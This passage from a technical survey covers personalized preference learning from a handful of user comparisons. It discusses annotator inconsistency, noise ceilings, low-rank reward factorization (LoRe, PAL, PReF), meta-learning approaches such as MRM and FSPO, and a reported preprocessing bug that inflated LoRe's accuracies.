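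The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation, which draws five annotators per prompt, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. This analysis also contains no repeated items. An annotator who gives a mild request 20 and a dangerous one on the same theme 90 looks inconsistent, while one who gives both 90 looks perfectly consistent. Filtering may remove people who draw finer distinctions as well as people who answer carelessly.

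### Asking the same people again

Only one retest here used ordinary chatbot requests and exactly the same responses, and it was small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

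| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 15-point gap is only weak evidence that strong preferences are more stable, plausible as that is. Its standard error is about 11 points, even before accounting for the answers coming from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be moves to a tie rather than reversals. In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were equally common in the retest, people who chose an option both times chose the same one about 83% of the time. Because the figure for slight preferences was low, the researchers tested their models only on "much better" pairs, which makes the test less noisy but leaves out close decisions.

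Larger retests exist for moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make them hard to recognize. People departed from their more common answer about 6–20% of the time, most often on pairs that involved several trade-offs. These rates are underestimates, because the usual answer is inferred from the same few choices. For example, someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would appear 66% consistent on average.

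In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, 52 people answered each repeated comparison up to 20 times. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on three contested pairs. Only five people never changed an answer. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice on about 80% of all possible comparisons, and models of different people did so on 73%. When the answers came from a fixed rule instead of a person, models of different sessions still matched on only 89%. About half of the mismatch between two models of one person therefore came from fitting them on only 60 comparisons, rather than from changes in how the person answered.

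People's consistency with themselves varies widely across other kinds of judgement. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters who followed written guidelines for choosing between annotations of a text were 90.5% consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale never changed their rating by more than one point when they repeated it. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated images again after six months and agreed with their earlier ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotator's taste may itself have changed in that time.

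People who answer inconsistently are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each participant, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable.

### The highest accuracy a model could reach

A person's random slips can't be predicted, so they limit a model's held-out accuracy. This limit is called the noise ceiling. The rate at which two human answers agree can be lower than the ceiling, because either answer could be a slip, whereas a model's prediction contains no slip of its own. Researchers sometimes treat the two as equal. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, and calls this a practical upper bound for any model trained on their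 labels.

To calculate the ceiling for one person, take the settled preference to be the answer she would give more often, and suppose that every answer has the same flip rate e. Two answers to the same question agree if neither is flipped or both are, so the test–retest agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for e gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If A is 0.80, e is about 0.11. A model that always predicts her settled preference is right whenever her recorded answer isn't flipped, so the highest accuracy a model can expect is about 0.89. If the experts in the example above shared one settled preference and were equally error-prone, a perfect model would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

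The assumption of equal flip rates is clearly wrong, as the kidney studies show, and it makes the ceiling look too high. If flip rates vary across questions with variance V, the ceiling is

$$C = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1 - 4V}}{2}$$

Three people with the same agreement of 0.80 can therefore have quite different ceilings:

| Pattern of flips | Average flip rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a flip rate of 0.11 | 0.11 | 89% |
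| Half never flip, half have a flip rate of 0.28 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 60% never flip, 40% are coin flips | 0.20 | 80% |

The last row is the worst case, because the ceiling can't fall below the agreement rate. The contested kidney pairs lie between the extremes. Based on the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers by the same person to a contested pair agreed about 80% of the time. Always predicting each person's usual answer would have been right 87% of the time, while the formula for equal flip rates gives 89%.

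Memory has a similar effect. If Ruth recognizes a share m of the repeated questions and gives her earlier answer to those, the observed agreement is m + (1 − m)A, where A is what it would be without memory. With m = 0.3, an observed 0.80 means A is only 0.71. The ceiling for new questions is then 83%, even with equal flip rates. A stable bias also raises agreement. Someone who always picks the left response is perfectly consistent if the positions never change. A long gap between sessions reduces recognition, but it also gives real preferences time to change.

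Any ceiling on accuracy applies only to the pairs used to measure it. The ceiling is higher when testing only on "much better" pairs, so accuracy on those pairs can't be compared with agreement measured on all pairs.

### Building inconsistency into the model

The simplest remedy gives each user a temperature, β, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, as the attention factor in Xing's model does. Choices are random when β is zero and approach perfect predictability as it grows. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets β as an annotator's ability. In a worked example where a typical reward gap multiplied by β is about 1, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. When a system fits one reward model to many users, a low β makes an erratic user's answers count for less. But if the shared rewards reflect the majority's taste,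 someone who consistently wants something else will fit them badly and receive a β near zero, as if they were answering at random.

An explicit flip rate, e, accounts for slips, which happen even when the gap between two responses is large. Each user gets their own e in the earlier formula q = e + (1 − 2e)p, so a user picks even an obviously better response only a fraction 1 − e of the time. The kidney answers look more like the temperature model with very few slips, since people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on easy pairs and 12–14% of the time on contested ones. Those participants had passed attention checks, and ordinary chatbot users may be less careful.

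Collecting more than a forced choice also helps. If Ruth can call a tie, the model can include a threshold θ that the gap in reward must overcome before she picks a response. She then picks A with probability σ(r_A − r_B − θ) and B with probability σ(r_B − r_A − θ), where σ is the logistic function, and otherwise calls a tie. With θ = 0.5 and equal rewards, she picks each response 38% of the time and calls a tie 24% of the time. A second, higher threshold separates "much better" from "slightly better".

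These thresholds have to differ between users. When experts judged aesthetic quality for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of ties varied between experts, from 0% to 25.7%. When they scored items from 1 to 5 instead, each expert's share of extreme scores fell between 10% and 81%. One person may therefore answer "much better" where another would answer "slightly better" for the same difference.

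Noise-robust losses change how the fitting procedure treats each label. One option replaces the recorded answer with a probability t that it is right:

$$-t \log P(\text{answer as recorded}) - (1-t) \log P(\text{answer reversed})$$

For t = 0.7, this loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, so a single hesitant answer can't push the gap towards infinity. The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues instead enlarges the gaps that flipped labels have shrunk. Softening suits a user with few labels, for whom overconfidence is the main danger, while the correction suits large datasets with a known flip rate.

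Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score, though they leave open whether this improves reward models. In a model fitted to Ruth alone, multiplying her whole loss by 0.5 would change nothing, because the same weights would still minimize it. The score matters only if the loss also penalizes departures from the average user, in which case a low score pulls her estimate towards the average.

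In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) use "robust" in another sense. They train the language model to do well under both its main reward model and the least favorable of several alternatives. This guards against errors in the fitted rewards but doesn't correct the labels.

### Weak preferences or noisy answers

All of these noise parameters, most clearly the temperature, are hard to estimate for one person. In a model fitted to Ruth alone, her choices depend on β multiplied by w, so doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction, and no amount of her data can separate them. Separating them requires a reward scale from elsewhere, such as one fitted to many other users. Even then, a low β could mean either that she answers erratically or that she cares little about the differences.

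The flip rate can in principle be separated from the strength of her taste, but not with ten comparisons. Let x be the difference in length, and suppose that it was 1 in every pair Ruth saw. Three explanations fit her eight choices out of ten equally well:

| Explanation | w | Flip rate | Picks the shorter at x = 1 | Picks the shorter at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate taste, no slips | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 98% |
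| Strong taste, some slips | 2.94 | 0.17 | 80% | 83% |
| Always prefers the shorter, more slips | Very large | 0.20 | 80% | 80% |

Telling these explanations apart requires pairs with a different gap. Obvious pairs reveal little about w, but they are useful for measuring slips. Ten comparisons at x = 3 would all favor the shorter response 86% of the time under the first explanation and 11% under the third. Telling the second from the third would take more than 500 comparisons at x = 3. Closer pairs separate those two better, since at x = 0.5 she would choose the shorter response 71% of the time under the second and 80% under the third. The calculation also assumes that she likes brevity without limit. If she finds very short answers rude, her choices will level off for a reason unrelated to slips.

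Repeating a question doesn't show whether a person's answers vary because of a moderate taste or because of slips. If Ruth has an 80% chance of picking one particular response each time, two of her answers agree 68% of the time in either case. Repeats do help distinguish noise from a taste missing from the model. If Ruth picks the longer response about her tax return every time, these exceptions to her usual choices aren't random, and the model needs another feature.

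Repeats also require many comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. With 20 repeats and an observed agreement of 0.80, the range within two standard errors is 0.62 to 0.98. Assuming equal flip rates, the ceiling is then somewhere between 75% and 99%. Twenty repeats are enough to detect someone who answers at random, but they take twice as many comparisons as Ruth has made in total. For a new user, a system has little choice but to start from a typical user's noise level and adjust it slowly.

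## Describing each user by a few weights on shared reward functions

Ten comparisons are far too few to fit 4,096 weights for Ruth, but they may be enough to fit two or three. Those few weights would describe her preferences well if people's tastes differ mainly over a few qualities, such as length, tone and caution. A system could then learn those qualities from thousands of other users and use Ruth's comparisons only to estimate how much she cares about each.

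Recommender systems have long relied on this idea. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, every row may be close to a weighted sum of the same few rows, so a new user's ratings of a few films are enough to estimate the rest. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, applies the idea to language models. A table with a column for every possible response would be too large, so LoRe replaces the shared rows with functions that can score any text.

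### Two basis functions and four comparisons

A frozen language model first turns a prompt x and a response y into an embedding e(x, y), a list of d numbers that summarizes them. A matrix V with d rows and K columns then turns the embedding into K scores. Each column acts as a basis reward function, which all users share. Finally, a user's K weights combine the scores into one reward:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

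where φₖ(x, y) is the score from column k. During training, the system fits V and every existing user's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss. When Ruth arrives, it keeps V fixed and fits only her weights. LoRe takes embeddings of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, and Bose and colleagues choose K between 2 and 50 by cross-validation. With K = 8, users share the 32,768 numbers in V, and each user adds only eight.

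Suppose V has two columns, one scoring brevity and the other warmth, and Ruth makes four comparisons. Each gap below is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

| Comparison | Brevity gap | Warmth gap | Predicted chance of her choice, signed weights | Predicted chance, non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 78% | 73% |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 60% | 27% |
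| 4 | +1 | +1 | 53% | 73% |

In the third comparison she chose the longer response, which was much less warm, so she seems to like brevity and dislike warmth. Weights of 1 for brevity and −0.75 for warmth would order all four pairs correctly, so the fit again needs a penalty on large weights. Adding half the sum of the squared weights to the loss gives weights of 0.69 and −0.55. If two new responses are equally long and one is two points warmer, these weights predict a 25% chance that she picks the warmer one.

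In practice, basis functions are unlabeled and aren't unique. Columns for "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", with weights of 0.07 and 0.62, would give Ruth the same rewards as separate columns for brevity and warmth. Eldagla and colleagues point out that when weights can be positive or negative, a single column therefore has no meaning of its own, and only the combined reward can be interpreted.

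### Why the sign of a weight matters

LoRe doesn't allow a weight of −0.55, because its weights can't be negative and must sum to one. For Ruth, the best such weights are 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth, which produce the last column of the table. A weight of 0 is as close as the model can get to representing a dislike of warmth. With these weights, the model gets the third comparison wrong and rates the equally long responses 50–50. However, the constraints keep her weights finite without a penalty.

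We can picture a basis function as an arrow in embedding space. The further a response lies in the arrow's direction, the higher its score. Two users with opposite tastes need arrows that point in opposite directions. With only one basis function, a signed weight can represent both users because it can reverse the arrow as well as stretch or shrink it. A non-negative weight can't reverse it. If the weights must also sum to one, the only possible weight is 1, and every user gets the same reward. Under both constraints, two basis functions limit the possible rewards to the segment between the two arrowheads, and three limit them to a triangle. If a user's taste lies outside that shape, the model approximates it with a point on the shape's edge.

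A second column that is the negative of the first solves the problem. If the columns are v and −v, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.8v, and swapping them gives −0.8v. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on their simulated users with opposite tastes. With one column, signed weights reached 89% held-out accuracy and LoRe reached 51%. With two columns, LoRe also reached 89%. The restriction can therefore require up to twice as many columns. It also makes the system depend more on who the existing users are. If none of them dislikes warmth, nothing in the training data favors a column that rewards its absence.

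### Finding the main lines of disagreement

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses signed weights. Its method, PReF, also addresses a problem in training. The basis scores and the weights multiply each other, so the loss has many local minima and the result depends on where the fitting starts. Finding a user's weights with V fixed avoids this problem because it is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer once the loss includes a penalty.

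PReF starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each entry records which response the user chose. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns whose weighted sums best reproduce the table, and maximum likelihood then refines these starting values. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs. A penalty on the squared user weights stops the fit from producing huge weights and tiny basis scores, or the reverse.

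This works only if many users judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play users and add 50 judgements per prompt. On this partly simulated version, with 40 answers from each new user, using more than six basis functions helped little. That is encouraging for few-shot adaptation, but it may reflect how language models imitate people more than how people differ.

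The researchers also tested PReF on simulated users with two traits each, such as preferring formal or concise responses. It scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning, covered in a later section, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. These figures shouldn't be compared with held-out accuracies, because the paper calls them win rates in one place and the area under a ROC curve, a measure of how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses, in another. PReF also chose its questions to suit each user, a technique covered later.

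### Ideal points

Under a weighted sum, if Ruth's weight on brevity is positive and nothing offsets it, the best response is an empty one. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each user an ideal point and reducing a response's reward as it gets further from that point. If Ruth's ideal length is 80 words, she prefers 100 words to 200, and 60 words to 10.

PAL doesn't fit the ideal point freely. It learns K prototype points p₁, …, p_K from all users and makes each user's point a a weighted average of them, again with non-negative weights that sum to one:

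$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k, \qquad r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u) \rVert^2$$

where f is a learned map from embeddings to a space in which distance reflects dissimilarity. If f is linear, expanding the squares splits the gap between two responses into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that is linear in the user's weights. This version of PAL is therefore a weighted sum plus a shared general taste. A second version replaces distances with prototype directions that depend on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues note that it is a special case of their own formula.

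Chen and colleagues also prove how much this structure helps. Let D be the size of the embedding, N the number of existing users, and m the number of comparisons, both for each of them and for the new user. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a new user's expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The first term is the error in the shared parts, and it shrinks as more users join. The second is the error in the new user's weights. It depends on K instead of D, so a system with five prototypes needs on the order of five comparisons per user rather than thousands. An earlier bound without prototypes required on the order of D comparisons per user.

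The guarantee is loose, however. The loss in the theorem never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative while its first term is above 1. With D = 4,096, D² is about 17 million, and the first term stays above 1 until there are more than 17 million users. The proof also assumes a linear f and pairs drawn at random from a sphere. Most importantly, "best achievable" means best among mixtures of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalize to people whose tastes lie outside those mixtures.

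### Similar users and named features

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) instead places a new user among similar existing ones. It builds a network that links each user to the responses they chose and, with a different kind of link, to those they rejected. Every user and response has a vector. In each round, the system updates each user's vector from the vectors of the responses they judged, and each response's vector from the vectors of the users who judged it. After several rounds, information has passed even between users who never judged the same response.

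For Ruth, the system finds existing users who chose at least one of the same responses as her. It averages their vectors, giving the most weight to users whose predicted preferences best match her answers. The resulting vector determines which of eight small adapters the reward model uses. With four kinds of simulated user and 16 answers each, this average gave 61.6% held-out accuracy, compared with 59.2% for a vector fitted directly to the new user's answers. But the system can find matches for Ruth only if she judges responses that other people have also judged, so the method suits a fixed questionnaire better than her own chats.

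*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need data from other users. It starts with a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible responses. GPT-4o identifies 20 features, such as humor, on which the responses differ. A small language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature, and the system then fits one signed weight per feature to the user's choices. Ruth could read these weights and object to them, which she can't do with LoRe's columns.

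Thonet and colleagues tested this on eight simulated users, who each picked the best of four answers to 50 questions. The weights predicted 75.3% of held-out picks. A reward model fine-tuned separately for each user predicted 72.0%, and random guessing would get 25%. Accuracy stayed high with as few as 16 picks. Fitting all eight users took seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning took 50 minutes on a powerful graphics card. However, the test favored named features, because GPT-4o wrote the answers, named the features and made the users' choices from descriptions such as "child-friendly, concise and humorous". If a real user cares about something outside the 20 named features, the weights can't capture it.

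Most of these methods make predictions from a single best set of weights, whether it comes from four answers or 40. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead infers a range of plausible weights that narrows as answers accumulate. Its loss also pulls the prediction towards 50% when the basis functions give different score gaps for a pair of responses. Suppose Ruth has equal weights on two basis functions, and one scores response A higher by 3 while the other scores B higher by 1. The average gap of 1 would normally mean a 73% chance that she picks A, but the correction lowers it to 65%. This makes sense if the weights are equal because little is known about Ruth, but if she really does value both qualities equally, the correction makes the prediction too close to 50%.

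### Giving the language model the weights directly

These systems still need a way to turn rewards into responses. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) skip the reward model and apply the same idea to the language model. Kirk and colleagues used this method, P-DPO, in PRISM-X to give each user ten artificial tokens. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, storing those tokens separately would take 40,960 numbers per user, while mixing them from ten shared components takes ten weights per user.

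P-DPO extends the DPO loss. For a comparison by user u, let

$$h_u = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β is the constant from the ordinary DPO loss. Write h₀ for the same quantity with a generic user's tokens in place of u's. The loss for the comparison is then

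$$-\alpha \log \sigma(h_u) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(h_0)$$

Every comparison therefore trains the model twice, once as Ruth's choice and once as a generic user's. At α = 1 the generic tokens would learn nothing, and at α = 0 Ruth's own weights would learn nothing. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their simulated experiments. The generic tokens matter because new users get them. P-DPO, as published, doesn't fit weights to a new user's comparisons. It could do so by keeping the shared components fixed, as LoRe does.

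In one experiment, Li and colleagues relabeled the choices of ten Reddit TL;DR workers so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model produced empty summaries for those three. Li and colleagues count this as success, because an empty summary maximizes the reward of someone who always prefers the shorter one. But hardly anyone who likes short summaries wants an empty one, so the result also shows how badly such a reward can extrapolate.

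For the six simulated users in P-SOUPS, P-DPO won 91% of matches against ordinary DPO and 70% against a model whose prompt stated the user's preference in words. GPT-4 both judged the matches and supplied the training labels. On choices that Kirk and colleagues collected from real people, the personal weights added only a marginal gain over training on everyone's pooled choices.

### Published accuracies and a correction

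The table gives held-out accuracy for new users, as each method's own paper reports it.

| Method | Users | Answers per new user | Shared model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | PersonalLLM, most diverse setting (simulated) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe | Reddit TL;DR (hired labelers) | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | PRISM (real people) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PAL | Reddit TL;DR with length-based labels (simulated) | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
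| CoPL | UltraFeedback-P, two kinds of user (simulated) | 8 | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| CoPL | UltraFeedback-P, four kinds of user (simulated) | 16 | 55.7% | 61.6% |

Most of the simulated users belong to a few distinct types that can be told apart from a handful of answers, but real people may not fall into such types. PAL's new users prefer either longer or shorter summaries, and in LoRe's test on PersonalLLM, each comparison is between a user's favorite response and their least favorite.

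CoPL gained little with two kinds of user for a different reason. The two kinds often agree, and a shared model was already right on 75% of the pairs where they agreed, though on only half of the pairs where they disagreed.

Comparisons between methods also need care. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats P-DPO by 36 percentage points on new users, but PAL had ten answers from each new user and P-DPO had none. PAL also does much worse in other researchers' experiments. Choi and colleagues measured PAL at 59.8% with two kinds of user, below the shared model's 62.8%.

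The most striking result in the table is LoRe's on PRISM, a ten-point gain for real people from about four answers each. This should be surprising, because the shrinkage formula given earlier, with the same assumed spread of tastes, gives four comparisons only a fifth of the weight in estimating one taste.

Eldagla and colleagues report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that a bug in LoRe's released preprocessing code affected the published accuracies. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around them in both the training and test data. A model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The code also used the wrong part of the pretrained network as its reference reward direction.

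Correcting both errors lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. These figures seem to come from the PRISM dataset, where the pretrained model also scores 59%. Bose and colleagues published an accuracy of 71%, far below 98%, so it is unclear how much the bug inflated each number in their paper. Eldagla and colleagues give no corrected figures for PersonalLLM or TL;DR.

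They also ran the corrected code on 200 Community Alignment users, who had a median of 225 comparisons. With five or more basis functions, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but correctly predicted 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 64% for the pretrained model. With a single basis function, which rules out personal weights, LoRe almost matched the pretrained model.

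## Meta-learning: training a model to adapt from a few examples

LoRe's held-out accuracy is weak, probably in part because its training optimizes features to explain choices that existing users have already made. The training never tests whether a few comparisons from one person are enough to predict that person's next choice, which is the prediction a system has to make for Ruth.

Meta-learning trains the model on this test. It treats each existing user as a separate task and splits the user's comparisons into a support set and a query set. The system adapts the model to the user with the support set, measures how well the adapted model predicts the query set, and changes the shared parts of the model to improve that prediction. If a user has 20 comparisons, the system might use five for support and 15 for the query, then split them randomly again in the next round. When Ruth arrives, her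 ten comparisons become the support set, and her future choices are the query set.

A model can adapt to a user by updating its weights with a few steps of gradient descent or, if it is a language model, by processing the user's comparisons as text in its prompt.

### A starting point for gradient steps

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced the best-known gradient method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017. It learns starting values θ from which a small step suits any given user. The inner update takes that step on user u's support set Sᵤ:

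$$\theta_u = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; S_u)$$

The outer update then improves the starting values, using the adapted model's loss on the query sets Qᵤ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_u \mathcal{L}(\theta_u; Q_u)$$

where α and β are step sizes. The second gradient is taken with respect to θ although the loss is measured at θᵤ, so the calculation has to pass through the inner step. By the chain rule, each user contributes

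$$\left(I - \alpha \nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta; S_u)\right) \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_u; Q_u)$$

The second derivatives make this expensive for a whole language model, which is one reason to adapt only a few weights per user.

Starting values can be good even if they don't predict anyone's choices well. If half of all users always want the shorter response and half always want the longer one, the best shared weight on shortness is zero, which predicts no better than chance. But starting from zero with α = 2, one comparison moves the weight to 1 or −1, and the model then gives the user's next choice a probability of 73%.

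For Ruth, one inner step does much the same job as the shrinkage described earlier. If she picks the shorter response k times out of n, a step from w = 0 on the summed loss gives w = α(k − n/2). Near zero, her own best estimate is about 4(k/n − 1/2), so the step covers a share αn/4 of the distance to it. Setting this share equal to the best weight on her own data, n/(n + 4/τ²), gives

$$\alpha = \frac{4}{n + 4/\tau^2}$$

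With ten comparisons and τ² = 0.25, α is 0.154. Her weight becomes 0.46, and the predicted chance that she picks the shorter response is 61%, the same as with shrinkage. MAML's advantage is that it can learn the starting point for many weights at once, along with the features those weights multiply.

The formula also shows that the best step size depends on the number of comparisons. If a system tuned α for ten comparisons and then received 50, one step would go almost twice as far as Ruth's own estimate. Averaging the loss instead of summing it prevents this overshoot, but then 50 answers move the weight no further than five answers in the same proportions.

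### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) apply MAML to personal rewards in *One Adapts to Any*. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), models each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared basis reward functions, as LoRe does. The inner step changes only the user's weights, and the outer step changes both the starting weights and the basis functions. The main experiments use two basis functions and one inner step. They split each training user's comparisons into 10% for the support set and 90% for the query set.

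MRM also gives more influence to users whose choices it predicts badly after adaptation. It multiplies user u's query loss by

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_u - c}{\gamma}\right)$$

where c is the median loss in the current batch of users and γ is 0.5. If a batch contains two users with losses of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. A high loss may mean that someone has unusual tastes, but it may also mean that they answer erratically, in which case the method gives noise more influence. The per-user temperatures described earlier do the opposite.

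This weighting raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below 50%, but much of that could be due to chance. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each user had ten independent test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

The table shows held-out accuracy for new users, averaged over 20 random splits of the users. All three methods start from the same embeddings.

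| Data | Comparisons per training user | Shared model | LoRe | MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (real people) | All available | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Reddit TL;DR (hired labelers) | 100 | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR (hired labelers) | 150 | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Each new TL;DR user supplied 50 comparisons. When Cai and colleagues varied this number, every method they tested became steadily more accurate with more comparisons, and MRM remained the most accurate. With embeddings from a newer reward model, MRM reached 65.2% accuracy on PRISM and 69.6–69.8% on TL;DR.

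These gains over a shared model are small, and adaptation may not explain most of them. With a single basis function, a positive personal weight only scales the rewards, so every user gets the same ranking of responses. Yet going from one basis function to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference.

The inner step is also tiny. MRM takes this step with Adam, an optimizer whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The learning rate on PRISM is 0.001, so if Adam restarts for each user, a new user's answers can change each of their two weights by at most about 0.001. A change that small would alter many predictions only if the basis scores were very large. The rise with more comparisons suggests that adaptation has some effect, but much of the gain may come from a better shared model.

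### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

A model can also adapt without changing its weights. Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, and meta-learning can train them to learn preferences this way. During training, the prompt contains the support set, and the loss measures the model's prediction error on the query set.

Siyan Zhao, John Dang and Aditya Grover introduced an early version, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), in 2023. It adds a small transformer, separate from the language model, that takes embeddings of a group's or user's earlier judgements and predicts the next one. GPO needs no fine-tuning for a new group. Zhao and colleagues worked mainly with multiple-choice survey questions. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues measured GPO at 64.2% for new users, the same as the shared model.

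Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train the language model itself in *FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimization. Each training example contains up to eight of a user's comparisons, followed by a new question with two possible answers. Let h be the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, as in DPO but without the constant β. The main version minimizes

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

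With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. Under the logistic loss, h would grow without limit when a user's choices are perfectly predictable. The fixed target prevents this, which matters here because the training users are simulated and deliberately predictable.

### Building 1,500 simulated users

Each simulated user in the main task, Roleplay, starts as a short description based on age, gender and location. GPT-4o writes questions such a person might ask. To get answers that differ in substance, a language model first lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes one answer for each, and several models contribute answers. This reduced the average similarity between answers to the same question from 0.94 with ordinary sampling to 0.71.

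The short descriptions leave most preferences unspecified, so a user might prefer a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When GPT-4o can't decide which answer a user would prefer, it picks one at random and adds a detail to the description that would justify the choice. It then uses the finished description to relabel the user's comparisons. The researchers also present each pair in both orders and discard it if the preferred answer changes.

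The added details made the labels much more consistent. Their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If every label were equally unpredictable, the less likely answer would have come up 34% of the time before and 3% afterwards. Singh and colleagues argue that such consistency is crucial for transfer to real people, but they report no test in which real people judge a model trained on the less consistent labels.

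The model can optionally write a description of the user before it answers. Training favors descriptions closer in meaning to the true one. In one example, the user was a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures. The model described a thoughtful, nature-loving person who values human connection, and it suggested volunteering in community gardens and nature reserves. The description matched some of her values but missed her age and job.

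### Simulated wins and fifty real people

In Roleplay, a GPT-4o judge that saw the user's true description compared each model's answers with those of the untuned model. Both the users and the questions were new.

| Model | Win rate against the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Untuned model with the user's comparisons in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Trained on pooled preferences, no information about the user | 72.4% |
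| FSPO, 8 comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO, 8 comparisons and a written description | 90.3% |
| Untuned model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

The pooled model achieved about two-thirds of FSPO's advantage over the untuned model without any information about the user. FSPO won 65.7% of matches when given one comparison from the user, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four comparisons to beat the pooled model.

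In the test with real people, 50 participants recruited through Prolific each compared nine pairs of answers, then chose between FSPO's answers and another model's on 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers 68% of the time against the untuned model and 72% against a model trained to imitate the varied answers in the dataset. The researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so the preference wasn't just for longer answers.

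But the participants never saw answers from the pooled model, which won 72% of its matches with simulated users. So FSPO's 68% could come entirely from answers that most people prefer. Giving the FSPO model another participant's nine comparisons would have been a good test of this, because only the personal information would differ.

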